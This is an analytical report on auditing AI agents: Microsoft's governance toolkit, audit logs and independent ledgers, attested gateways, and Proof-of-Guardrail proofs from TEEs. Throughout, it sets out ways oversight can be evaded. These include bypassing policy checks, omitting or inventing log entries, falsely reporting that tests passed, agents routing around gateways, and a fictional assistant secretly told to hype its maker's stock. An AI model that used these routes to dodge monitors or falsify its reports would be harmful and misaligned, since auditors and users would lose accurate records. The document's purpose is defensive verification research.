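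The toolkit evaluates each action separately, so an agent can do harm through a series of permitted steps. In Microsoft's example, an agent may read a customer database and may also post messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Nothing stops it from posting the customer list in a public channel. Siddique, who created the toolkit, describes a partial fix in which the agent declares its plan, a person or program approves it, and the toolkit compares each action with the plan. This can catch an agent that departs from its plan, but not one that follows a harmful plan that has been approved. Under one setting, an unplanned action still goes ahead and only triggers an alert and a lower trust score.

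### Changes since May 2026

Microsoft's *Releases* page lists more than 15 security fixes in version 4.0.0, from 1 June, including some that closed ways around the authorisation checks. Version 4.1.0 followed on 9 June and added rules that depend on time or cost. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake that covers version 4.1.0, still lists the gap with sequences of actions. It also reports that independent testers had published 15 ways to bypass the toolkit, though they considered the architecture sound in theory. The reviewers found no documented production deployments and recommended a small trial on a non-critical agent.

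The larger change is a new policy layer, the Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft announced on 2 June and has built into the toolkit's code for version 5.0. It can check an agent at eight points, from start-up and the user's first input to the final answer and shutdown. At each point, the host (the operator's program around the agent) sends the policy layer a snapshot of the situation, and the layer returns a verdict such as allow, deny or ask a person. The snapshot can include the agent's earlier actions, so a rule could block a Slack message because the agent has just read a confidential file. This partly closes the gap with sequences of actions.

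This works only if the host describes the situation accurately. The host must also follow the verdict, because Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* makes it responsible for enforcement. In one of Microsoft's examples, a rule stops an agent from emailing anyone outside the company. If the host put a colleague's address in the snapshot but sent the message to a competitor, the policy layer would still approve the email.

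The new design could still help an auditor, because the same policy and inputs always give the same verdict. An auditor with both could recalculate past decisions and find any that didn't follow the policy. By default, however, the records leave out the tool arguments and the model's output, so the operator would have to keep these separately, and the auditor would still have to trust that they were genuine.

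### Protection from the agent and protection from the operator

Microsoft built the toolkit to protect companies from their own agents. Its *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* covers dangers such as agents that impersonate other agents, hidden instructions in documents, and employees who approve unsafe actions under time pressure. It does not cover an operator who sets out to deceive a regulator. Microsoft's later security products have the same focus. In October 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the approach as treating AI models "like insider risks", according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026).

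For this purpose the toolkit provides real protection. An agent that has read a malicious document may try to delete records, but it can't use persuasion to get past a rule that runs outside the model. The documented limits still matter to an honest operator. The gap in handling sequences of actions is probably the most serious, because it can let an agent leak data even when the toolkit is set up correctly. But an honest operator wants the rules to work, and it can turn on strict mode, check that the policy files have loaded and add other defences where the toolkit is weak.

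A regulator or customer who doubts the operator gets no such protection. For example, the operator could promise a regulator that two people will approve every deletion, then delete inconvenient records without asking anyone.

The company could edit the policy file, delete the records and change the file back. The log would then accurately record the deletions as permitted, and its chain would be intact. Each entry could also name the policy version that applied, but in version 1.0 of the specification the entry's hash doesn't cover that field, so the company could alter it later without breaking the chain.

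If a company switched the toolkit off for an hour, there would be no entries for that hour, and to an outsider it would look as if the agents had been inactive. The compliance reports wouldn't show the gap either. They count a requirement as met unless the toolkit has recorded a violation, so a company that kept the toolkit off for the whole reporting period would get a perfect score.

The company could also bypass the toolkit while leaving it running. An employee could delete the records with a separate script that uses the database password, or a developer could give the deletion tool a harmless name, which Microsoft lists as a way to evade rules that depend on names. Strict mode would block a tool with an unfamiliar name, but the operator decides whether to turn this mode on.

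The toolkit's own checks don't change this. One command compares the hashes of the toolkit's files with a saved list to detect tampering, but the operator makes the list and runs the command. Osborn and Challener saw this weakness in all software-only defences. Another command checks the toolkit's coverage of ten common security risks and produces what Microsoft's *Tutorial 04 — Audit Logging & Compliance* calls an "attestation". This document has a hash, but it isn't remote attestation by hardware because no chip signs it.

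Microsoft is mostly careful about what it claims for the toolkit. It describes the toolkit as enforcement infrastructure, not a ready-made compliance solution. Its *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment* (2026), which compares the toolkit with the American government's AI risk framework, is labelled an internal self-assessment. The tutorial is less careful, saying that agents' actions belong in a "tamper-proof log" so that a company can tell auditors exactly what an agent did and who authorised it. But Microsoft's *ADR-0017*, which records the decision to use a hash chain, acknowledges that the chain offers no protection if someone replaces all of it, unless a copy of its hash exists elsewhere. The preview version doesn't send a copy anywhere, although the tutorial suggests that operators publish the latest hash for outside auditors. The tutorial also shows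 how to sign the entries, but with a secret that the company chooses.

Microsoft has begun to add hardware attestation for a narrower purpose, protecting agents' signing keys. Microsoft's *ADR 0010* (2026), a design proposal from April, addresses the risk that an attacker who breaks into a server could copy an agent's key and impersonate the agent from another machine. It proposes that a key service release the key only to an attested virtual machine in an AMD TEE. A bank that receives requests from another company's agent could then refuse any agent whose key lacked this protection. Version 4.0.0 includes basic, optional support for such keys.

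The signed report ties the agent's identity and key to a particular protected machine. It would be evidence about the rules only if independently approved reference values also covered the toolkit and its policy files. The first version would run on Microsoft's cloud and use Microsoft's attestation and key services, so an outsider would have to trust Microsoft as well as AMD. The company could still delete the records with an ordinary database password.

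## An agent's own log and the need for a second record

The harness that runs an AI agent usually produces the record of what the agent did. A product such as Microsoft's toolkit can add another log, but the company running the agent controls both. If someone later disputes what the agent did, an auditor who wasn't there has to work from these files. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an auditor can learn from them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that these files can never support some claims, however carefully the company signs the log.

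### What readers learned from the harness's record

Dai and colleagues ran five open-source coding harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real systems, such as a "dry run" option that writes to disk anyway, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs. Each harness tried each task twice using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which produced 140 records.

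Three models then examined the records: Claude Sonnet 5 again, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They had to reconstruct the agent's steps, name the fault in the software and say whether the agent had fixed it, quoting passages as evidence. A script classified each quoted passage by who had written it. The researchers also made altered copies of 115 records, each with one message removed, rewritten or invented, and asked the models whether anyone had tampered with them. Thirty-three human volunteers did parts of the same work.

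| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Evidence the script counted as corroborated | Flagged altered copies | Flagged genuine copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 runs | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

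The records were useful, since the models named the fault in only 3% to 17% of runs when they had just the finished code. But all three models often counted an agent's statement that all checks passed as corroboration, though it only repeats the agent's account, unlike the output of a test program. Even the script's figures overstate corroboration, because they include test output that the harness had copied into the record. Only 16% to 22% of the quoted passages came from text that the harness hadn't written.

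None of the readers could reliably spot tampering. Gemini flagged most of the altered copies, but it also flagged 42% of the genuine ones, so its flags would be of little use to an auditor. Missing messages were especially hard to notice. Claude flagged 39% of the copies with a message removed, the human panel 35% and DeepSeek 22%. The researchers had made the forgeries fairly carefully, correcting giveaways such as reused timestamps until Claude, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time.

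Dai and colleagues also used AI models to inspect the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They found no record that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written. Three frameworks kept a lasting audit log that an outsider would have to take on trust, and the other thirteen had no lasting audit log. Humans rechecked a sample of the results, but only for other features. A model from a different company scored all sixteen frameworks again and also found no record that an outsider could check in this way.

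### A hash chain over false records

Tamper-evident logging does not solve this problem. The researchers modified one harness, aider, to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph, which the model never wrote, saying that the model had rerun the tests and they all passed. A hash chain over aider's records verified in all 28 cases because the fingerprints matched what aider had written. Comparing the records with a separate log from outside the harness exposed all 28 falsifications.

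Zhao and colleagues cite this result, 0 of 28 against 28 of 28, from an early version of the study, and the version of 19 November 2026 reports the same figures. The zero would hold for any harness, since a chain covers only what its writer puts into it. But the 28 of 28 comes from one harness and two falsehoods that the study's researchers planted, so it is weak evidence of how an outside log would perform against falsehoods nobody had planned for.

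### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues place an outside record-keeper, which they call a second writer, at two points that a harness cannot avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply, and a monitor on the machine logs every program that starts and every file that changes. Both write to a ledger that the harness cannot edit, and a public timestamping service dates the latest entry. A short program then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions to find messages that the harness omitted, invented or rewrote.

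The researchers tested the comparison on 115 altered records that they had not used to write its rules, and it detected 109 of them. It also wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 genuine records, mostly because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model and so never passes through the proxy. Adding exceptions to the rules cut the false alarms to one, but the researchers wrote some of these exceptions after seeing the records. They therefore stopped changing the rules and collected 84 new records, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model in three of the harnesses. This time the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 genuine records.

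One of the two misses was a change that a dishonest company might well want to make, from "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last test output of a run. The monitor can expose such a change through the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, but it does not keep the original text. Exit codes also helped when the researchers had a harness show the model a false test result and write the same result in the record. The proxy logged the false result as genuine, but the exit codes exposed it in all 11 runs where this happened.

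The researchers then gave DeepSeek the comparison rules and the ledger entries and asked it to invent messages that would escape detection. It failed in all 65 attempts with new text. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because the rules checked only whether the model had ever said that sentence. After the first round, the researchers added one line to fix this, and the revised rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

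The ledger also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. In the GPT-5.5 runs, SWE-agent's records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model made. SWE-agent had refused most of these calls, for instance because the model sent several at once. This looks like careless engineering, but an auditor relying on those records would have missed some of what the agent attempted.

Giving the ledger to the model examiners barely changed how often they named the fault. On the main set of runs, it raised the share of corroborated evidence by about five points for Claude and not at all for the others. The benefit came from comparing the two accounts mechanically, so an auditor who received both files and only read them would probably gain little.

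### Claims that records can settle

Companies make claims about their agents, such as that a person approves every external email. Zhao and colleagues call such a claim auditable if it specifies the policy the agent must follow, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each record. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records, and must set the rule for judging the claim before reaching any verdict. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems but doesn't specify which records would settle such a claim.

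In a worked example, a company's agent sends emails. A policy called P-7 requires a user to approve any external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The approval, called a grant, must name the recipient and include the hash of the attachment. The company claims that the agent followed P-7 throughout March. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records the emails that leave. Teams other than the agent's own run the server and the gateway.

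The auditor's rule can return three verdicts. "Supported" means the claim is true, "contradicted" means it is false, and "undecidable" means the records are consistent with the claim being true or false. A sound rule never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

### Why the agent's own records cannot support the claim

Suppose the auditor has only the records that the agent and its team wrote. The log lists three emails and an approval for each. The proof compares two versions of the March log.

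1. In one version, the agent sent those three emails, all with approval, and no others. The claim is true.
2. In the other, the agent sent the same three emails and a fourth that nobody had approved, and left the fourth out of its log. The claim is false.
3. The auditor receives exactly the same files in both versions.
4. A rule that reads the same files has to return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if there were four emails, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there were three.
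5. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable".

No matter how long the log is or how clean its entries look, the agent could have committed a violation without recording it. A sound rule that uses only these records can therefore never return "supported".

Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because the agent's team would sign and link the same three entries in both versions of March. Even if the team deposited the log's latest hash with a regulator every night, the deposits would be identical in both versions. They would prove the log's integrity, meaning that nobody had changed an entry since the deposit, but not its completeness, meaning that every email had an entry. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier framework that Zhao and colleagues build on, grades the integrity of records on a scale that runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained logs to signed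 ones, so a log could get the top grade with half its events missing.

The proof assumes only that an omission is possible. An auditor might reasonably think one unlikely, perhaps because the company has a good record or surprise inspections have found nothing, and ordinary audits don't require certainty. But these reasons come from outside the log, so the auditor should weigh them separately and not count a valid signature as evidence that nothing was omitted.

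The claim is easier to contradict than to support. One unapproved email contradicts it, provided the auditor has a complete list of grants to confirm that none covers that email. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have shown any violation.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the agent's team may leave out actions but never invents them. The false test reports in the aider experiment show that a harness can both omit and invent actions. Without the assumption, the team's records are even less useful, but the proof still holds because it requires only an omission.

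### The March emails

At first the auditor has only the list of tools the agent may use and a configuration file that requires approvals. Both describe the system's setup but record no emails, so the auditor cannot tell from them whether the claim is true.

The auditor then looks at individual emails. For one, the agent's log and the records from the server and the gateway all show the same recipient and attachment hash, and the server has recorded the user's approval, so that email complied with P-7.

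For another email, the agent's interface recorded that someone clicked to confirm, and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log contains no grant. The interface belongs to the agent, so the confirmation is the agent's own record of an approval, and P-7 requires a grant on the server. The email therefore broke the policy, which is enough to contradict the claim for the whole of March.

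A third email has no grant in any surviving record, but the company lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log as a separate failure. Otherwise a company could avoid being found in violation by losing the relevant log.

Finally, the agent's team supplies a log that it has signed and hash-chained. The log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The signatures authenticate only the three logged entries. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but this doesn't yet contradict the claim, which covers only what the agent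 sent. The verdict stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected to it, shows who sent the email. A second record therefore has to identify who acted as well as what happened.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) expresses such a gap as coverage, M/N, where N is the number of events that should have an entry and M is the number that do. If the agent sent the fourth email, its log covers 3/4 of the emails. An auditor who took N from the log would get 3/3, because N would not include the missing email, so N has to come from another source. Even full coverage shows only that the log contains the events someone knew to expect.

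Zhao and colleagues invented these records and have not tested their method on a real company. The proof doesn't depend on a test, but nobody yet knows how often real records would let an auditor reach a verdict.

### Who counts as independent

The mail gateway is a good second writer for the company's internal auditor, because the agent's team can't edit the gateway's log. But a regulator is auditing the whole company, which owns the gateway, the authorisation server and the agent. The company's management could have the fourth email removed from the gateway's log or never recorded there. The three logs could then agree in both versions of March, and the proof would apply to all of them together. Zhao and colleagues define an independent writer as one outside the audited party's control, so the gateway isn't independent when the regulator audits the company.

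Separate teams still make concealment harder, since more people must take part and any of them might talk, but a regulator shouldn't rely on that. An outside engineering firm helped write Volkswagen's cheating software, and regulators learned of the problem from exhaust measurements. Sending the gateway's entries to the regulator as they are recorded is more useful. This prevents the company from editing them after a complaint, but not from leaving an email out of the log.

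The ledger in Dai and colleagues' study has the same weakness. It protects against a harness that reports falsely, but only if whoever runs the ledger is honest. The researchers accept that if the operator can rewrite the ledger, it becomes a consistency check under the operator's control. They therefore compared it with the model provider's own copies of the calls it received. They retrieved copies of all 708 calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. For two harnesses added later, however, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

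This works for a company that rents its model from someone else. When an AI developer runs agents on its own model, the provider and the operator are the same company, so there is no outside copy.

### Records that outsiders already hold

Many of the actions that regulators care about leave a record with a third party. A bank has a list of the payments an agent makes, and an exchange has the orders for any shares it trades. A regulator can get these records directly and compare them with the agent's log, just as financial auditors already ask third parties to confirm figures in a company's accounts. This requires no special hardware, and the records exist whether or not the operator cooperates.

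Some of these records make it easier than others to check whether the agent's log is complete. A bank statement lists every payment from an account, so the regulator can find any the log omits with one request, but it needs to know about all the accounts the agent could use. Emails are harder to check because no recipient knows how many others there were, and the regulator can't ask recipients it has never heard of. It could ask recipients to confirm a sample of the logged emails, which would catch invented entries but not missing ones.

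*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes making such records routine. Each service an agent calls would sign a receipt containing the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and reply. The service would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log that nobody could edit without detection. Figuera does not count a proxy on the operator's premises as an independent witness, even if it has its own signing key, and rejects several existing products for that reason.

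The design is meant to protect an owner whose agent runs on someone else's machines. A regulator investigating the owner would need the owner's help to read the receipts. Figuera also acknowledges that a service could collude with the operator, that an agent which avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and that services currently have no reason to issue them. A regulator could more easily give banks or exchanges, which it may already oversee, a reason to issue receipts than it could the thousands of other services an agent might call.

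Other events leave no trace outside the company. An agent might read employees' medical files, or delete records from an internal database after two people supposedly approved the deletion. A developer might claim that its systems never use customers' conversations for a certain purpose. No bank or recipient can confirm any of this, so the regulator has to rely on the company's own records.

### When an attested gateway fills the gap

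Attestation could substitute for an outside witness. Suppose the company routes its agent's actions through a gateway that logs them inside a TEE, and the regulator has reviewed the gateway's code and checks its measurement. Managers couldn't quietly change the code to leave out certain actions. The log would be kept on the company's premises but outside its control, as long as the company couldn't defeat the hardware's protections.

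However, the gateway can record only the actions that reach it. A complete record requires what security engineers call complete mediation, a principle from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Under this principle, every access to a protected object must pass through the check that governs it. As *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out, mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through the gateway. A regulator also has to rule out ways for the company's employees to bypass it.

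*Proof of Execution* (2026) sets out conditions under which a gateway's log is complete. The gateway must hold the only credentials that allow lasting changes to the system. Before each change, it must send an entry to a recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement. Only the recorder may have its signing key. If these conditions hold, every lasting change has an earlier entry, but a single leaked gateway credential would let someone make changes without one.

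A company can switch off Microsoft's toolkit for an hour and leave no sign of what its agents did. Exclusive credentials also prevent this, because if only the gateway can act, switching it off stops the actions too. The company might still try to delete entries afterwards. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording the work of several agents, numbers the entries on each channel and continuously publishes fingerprints of them, so that a deleted entry leaves a visible gap. It would not reveal an action that never went through the gateway, because that action was never numbered.

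Even people trying to prevent bypasses can easily miss them. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested a gateway that ran on a separate machine from the agent. When two agent harnesses kept their built-in tools for files, commands and web access, the model used those tools for the sensitive action without going through the gateway. Kodathala's remedies include turning off the overlapping tools, restricting the agent's network access and keeping secrets on the gateway's side. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a gateway in an operating system's core, originally claimed to cover all 123 paths by which an agent could act. A later automated count found 59 paths, of which 43 passed through a check. The current version withdraws the original claim and discloses six paths that have no check.

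A regulator should therefore ask for evidence that the gateway is the only route, not just a diagram that shows it in the middle. *ZeroGate* (2026) suggests that a tester try to reach the destination directly with the agent's own credentials, then stop the gateway and check that no other program can carry out the protected action. These tests can reveal a bypass, but passing them doesn't prove that none exists. *ZeroGate* also describes an alternative to exclusive credentials, in which the receiving system refuses any request without the gateway's authorisation.

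Whether the gateway can be the only route depends largely on who controls the thing it protects. A bank can make it the only route for payments by releasing the credential only to the attested gateway. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes a small demonstration of the same idea from October 2024, in which a TEE held the login credentials for an AI agent's X account so that outsiders could check that no human was posting. In both cases an outside institution decides which credentials work. But the bank already has a list of the payments, so a regulator that only wants to know what the agent paid can ask the bank and doesn't need the attested gateway.

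A regulator would most need the gateway for a database on the company's own servers, but exclusive credentials are also hardest to establish there. The company created the administrator's password, owns the disks and keeps the backups, so an employee can read or delete records without using the gateway. Engineers could prevent employees from reading the data by encrypting it with a key that only the gateway holds, provided no unencrypted copy remains elsewhere. An employee could still destroy the encrypted files, though the regulator could discover the loss by comparing the remaining files with the gateway's log.

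## Proof-of-Guardrail: showing a user that a safety filter ran

Someone who asks an online agent for investment advice may only want to know that the answer went through the safety filter the developer advertises, and doesn't need a complete record of the agent's actions. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can prove the filter was applied to an individual answer. The user can check the proof on their own, while the developer keeps the agent secret.

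A guardrail is a filter or set of rules that screens an agent's inputs, tool calls and answers. Sahara AI, which employs most of the project's researchers, describes a fictional financial assistant on the project's web page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A company called ALICE advertises the assistant as fact-checked and unbiased. But ALICE has turned off the fact-checker and secretly instructed the model to promote ALICE's own stock, exaggerating if necessary. A user who asks about the stock is told it will rise tenfold within a year, and nothing in the chat shows that the fact-checker is off.

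An auditor could inspect the assistant, but Jin and colleagues argue that developers treat their agents' instructions as trade secrets, and that agents working across many platforms have no single auditor every user trusts.

### Measuring the filter and hiding the agent

The system divides the software into a public part and a secret part. The public part is a wrapper program, which contains the filter and its settings and carries every message into and out of the agent. The secret part is the agent itself. Producing a proof takes five steps:

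1. The developer starts the wrapper in a TEE, which records the wrapper's measurement, m.
2. The wrapper loads the secret agent. The TEE has already taken the measurement, so m reveals nothing about the agent.
3. A user sends a question, x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the filter and produces a response, r.
4. The wrapper computes d = H(x, r), a hash of the question and response together, and asks the TEE for a signed document containing m and d.
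5. The user receives the response and the document.

The user then checks that the signature leads back to the TEE platform's published key, that m equals the reference value for the published wrapper, and that d equals the user's own hash of the question and response.

The TEE would sign any hash that the wrapper gave it, so the argument also depends on the wrapper's code. Because the code is public, anyone can confirm that it submits only filtered responses for signing. Sokolov's experiment also tied an agent's reported outcome to a machine's measurements, but those measurements didn't cover the program that wrote the record, whereas in Proof-of-Guardrail they do.

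### One answer and its proof

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on its owner's behalf. They ran it with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on a server rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), in a type of TEE called a Nitro Enclave. Inside the enclave, the wrapper sets up a local server as OpenClaw's only language model. This server forwards requests to the real model and applies the filter to everything that passes through. The server holds each answer until the text is complete, so the filter can examine all of it.

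With this system in place, the fictional ALICE assistant answers the same question differently. The wrapper adds a public instruction to give balanced information and recommend a licensed adviser, and the fact-checker runs. The assistant now replies that the stock has shown mixed signals and suggests consulting an adviser. When the user asks for proof, the assistant returns a document with these fields:

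| Field | Sample value | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Module ID | i-0abc...1 | Which enclave produced the document |
| Timestamp | 1730461696000 | When, in milliseconds since 1970 (here 1 November 2024) |
| PCR0 | c6d10c... | Hash of the whole enclave image, including the operating system |
| PCR2 | 998908... | Hash of the application code, including the filter |
| Certificates | The enclave's certificate and those above it | Whether the signature leads back to Amazon |
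| Custom digest | 27d0dff5... | SHA-256 hash of the response |

The user first follows the certificates to Amazon's root certificate. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by a security firm, advises getting that certificate from a trusted source, since a forger could supply a false one with the document. Next, the user compares PCR2 with the published value, which begins 998908e2. If ALICE had removed the fact-checker from the wrapper, these would differ. Finally, the user hashes the answer and compares the result with the digest, which would expose any later edit. (The sample values are only illustrative. The digest starts with the same eight characters as one from an unrelated conversation in the paper.)

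These instructions are incomplete because they require the user to check only PCR2. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR2 covers the application but not the Linux kernel or start-up code. A developer could keep the published application, install a kernel that interferes with the filter in memory, and still match PCR2. Checking PCR0 as well would reveal the changed kernel, and Trail of Bits recommends checking PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 together.

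In a demonstration on Telegram, a user with $20,000 in savings asked the researchers' bot whether to put it all into a new crypto token, and requested an attested answer. The bot advised against it and added a summary containing the line "tee_verified: true". The language model wrote that line, so the user should ignore it and check the signed document.

In the printed conversation, the answer on the screen begins "You should not put the entire $20,000", but the response supplied with the document begins "Do not put the whole". This version of the system probably allows such differences because the agent submits its intended answer for signing and then writes its message to the user. The two answers mean the same thing here, but a developer could instruct the agent to have a cautious answer signed and then send a bolder one. Users therefore need to hash the text they read on the screen.

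The Telegram version also leaves the question out of the hash. A developer could take a signed answer such as "Yes, that's a sensible amount" from a conversation about a savings account and show it to someone asking about the token. The document's date gives the user some protection. Gonzalez, in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*, notes that the enclave's certificate expires three hours after AWS issues it. Including a nonce from the user, which the document has room for, would prevent this reuse.

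### Tampering tests, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues tested the checks by changing a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. The checks detected all 210 changes. This is good evidence that the researchers implemented the cryptography correctly, which can't be taken for granted after the missing nonce check in Veraison. But the tests covered only changes that hashes and signatures are designed to catch. The researchers didn't try to get a harmful answer past a working filter or break the wrapper from inside.

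Proof-of-Guardrail reports delays measured with two filters. Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, screened conversations from the public dataset ToxicChat. Loki, an open-source fact-checker, picked out the claims in answers to factual questions and searched the web for evidence.

| Task | Ordinary server | In the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
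| Writing the response (ToxicChat) | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing the response (factual questions) | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |
| Producing the signed document | None | 98 ms | Not applicable |
| Checking it on the user's side | None | 5 ms | Not applicable |

The added delay comes mainly from encryption and from relaying network traffic, because an enclave has no network connection of its own. The percentages are rough because response times varied widely between requests. The delay is tolerable for a chatbot. With Loki, most of the wait comes from the fact check itself, which takes 16 seconds on an ordinary server, and the enclave adds about four more.

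Running costs rose much more. The enclave needed a server costing $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small server that can run OpenClaw without an enclave. That is about $138 a month compared with $7.50. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the enclave having to hold its entire operating system and all supporting software in memory. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* lists no extra charge for enclaves, but they don't work on the type of small server used in the comparison, and most Intel and AMD servers need at least four virtual processors to host one. The 18.5-fold increase therefore applies to a hobbyist with one small bot, while a company that already rents large servers with spare capacity might pay little more.

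### Proof that a filter ran and proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as proof of safety. In their tests of the two filters, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false statements but also flagged 39% of the true ones. Each unsafe answer that Llama Guard missed could have carried a valid proof. A developer could choose a more accurate filter, but any unsafe answer it missed could still carry the same proof.

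A proof of execution shows that a task was done as agreed only if the statement it proves includes the agreed conditions, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for AI agents. Proof-of-Guardrail can therefore show that a developer kept a promise to run Loki, but not a promise to give accurate financial advice.

A dishonest developer can also exploit the filter's errors. The filter's code must be public for users to match a measurement to a filter they know, so the developer can study the code too. ALICE could run a private copy of the fact-checker, try thousands of secret instructions, and keep the ones that produce misleading answers the filter accepts, all without users seeing the trials. Volkswagen's engineers had a similar advantage because regulators published the driving sequences for the emissions test. Even without tuning its instructions, ALICE could ask the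 agent a customer's question twenty times and deliver the most flattering answer that passed, with a valid proof.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could defeat the filter in this way, but didn't measure how hard that would be. Sahara AI's *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe* argues that defeating the filter is harder than skipping it, and that researchers can test and repair a public filter. Both points seem right, though a filter that misses almost half of unsafe content may be easy to defeat.

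### Weak points around the filter

The TEE takes the measurement before the agent enters the enclave, so the measurement doesn't cover the agent. If the agent could run its own commands there, it might rewrite the filter in memory or request a signature on text the filter never saw, and the measurement would stay the same. This is a serious concern with OpenClaw, which developers use because it can carry out many kinds of action. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the secret part to written instructions, which can't execute anything, and fixing any flaws in the wrapper. In *ClawGuard*, a company post about the prototype, Jin says the assurance holds only if nobody can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, and lists stronger restrictions on execution as future work. A reviewer would need to examine how the wrapper confines the agent as well as how the filter works.

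Some of the most important computation also happened outside the enclave. The researchers used outside services for every language model call, including those to Llama Guard 3, which they reached through OpenRouter. The proof therefore shows that the wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter and applied the verdict it received, but not that Llama Guard produced that verdict. The wrapper can check that it has connected to the genuine OpenRouter, but not which model OpenRouter used.

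Intermediaries of this kind can read everything that passes through them, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can't tell whether one has returned the model's exact response or a substitute. The public code identifies these services, and Jin and colleagues leave the user to decide whether to trust them. Running Llama Guard inside the enclave would remove one of them, but the model has eight billion parameters and at the usual precision would fill roughly all the memory of the server Jin and colleagues rented, so the developer would need a larger, more expensive one.

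### Answers that come without a proof

The Telegram bot supplies a proof when the user asks for one or when the agent decides to offer one. ALICE could run two copies of its assistant, one in an enclave and one without a filter, and send the enclave only the questions that request a proof. Each proof would be valid, but customers who didn't ask for one would get unfiltered answers, much as Volkswagen's cars fully controlled their emissions only during tests. Sahara AI's claim that the system eliminates skipped and weakened filters therefore holds only for answers whose proofs someone checks.

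Users can protect themselves by refusing any answer that lacks a valid proof. Checking takes about five milliseconds, so an app could do it automatically and hide answers that fail. In Xie and colleagues' own system, an intermediary that runs partly in a TEE, the user's software verifies the enclave before sending the request. Adding this stricter rule to Proof-of-Guardrail would keep ALICE from learning the question before showing that the agreed wrapper was running, though each answer would still need its own proof.

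A regulator has a harder task, because it wants to know whether ALICE filtered everyone's answers but sees only the proofs that someone gives it. An agent's own log has the same completeness problem. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft specification from July, proposes a signed receipt for each response, containing hashes of the request and response and a sequence number. A gap in the numbers might reveal a missing receipt, but numbering restarts whenever the software does, and the draft treats the numbers as informational only. As with HANSARD's numbered entries, running an unfiltered copy of the assistant outside the enclave would leave no gap in the numbers.

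### Amazon's two roles

The Nitro Hypervisor, Amazon's software for dividing a server among customers, measures the enclave and generates the signed document. Amazon also owns the server and the key at the top of the certificate chain. Trail of Bits concludes that users must trust Amazon completely. It contrasts this with Intel's SGX, where Intel holds the attestation key and a separate cloud company can run the machine. A dishonest cloud company would have to obtain Intel's key or defeat the chip's protections to forge SGX evidence.

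Jin and colleagues see an advantage in relying on a company that already hosts the agent, because users then don't need to trust another organisation to audit whether the filter ran. Amazon is also well placed to check a small developer, who has no access to Amazon's signing keys and can't physically tamper with the servers, as an operator with its own data centre could. The signed evidence would be worth much less if Amazon ran the agent itself, because Amazon would then be vouching for its own software. A government investigating such an agent would need another root of trust.

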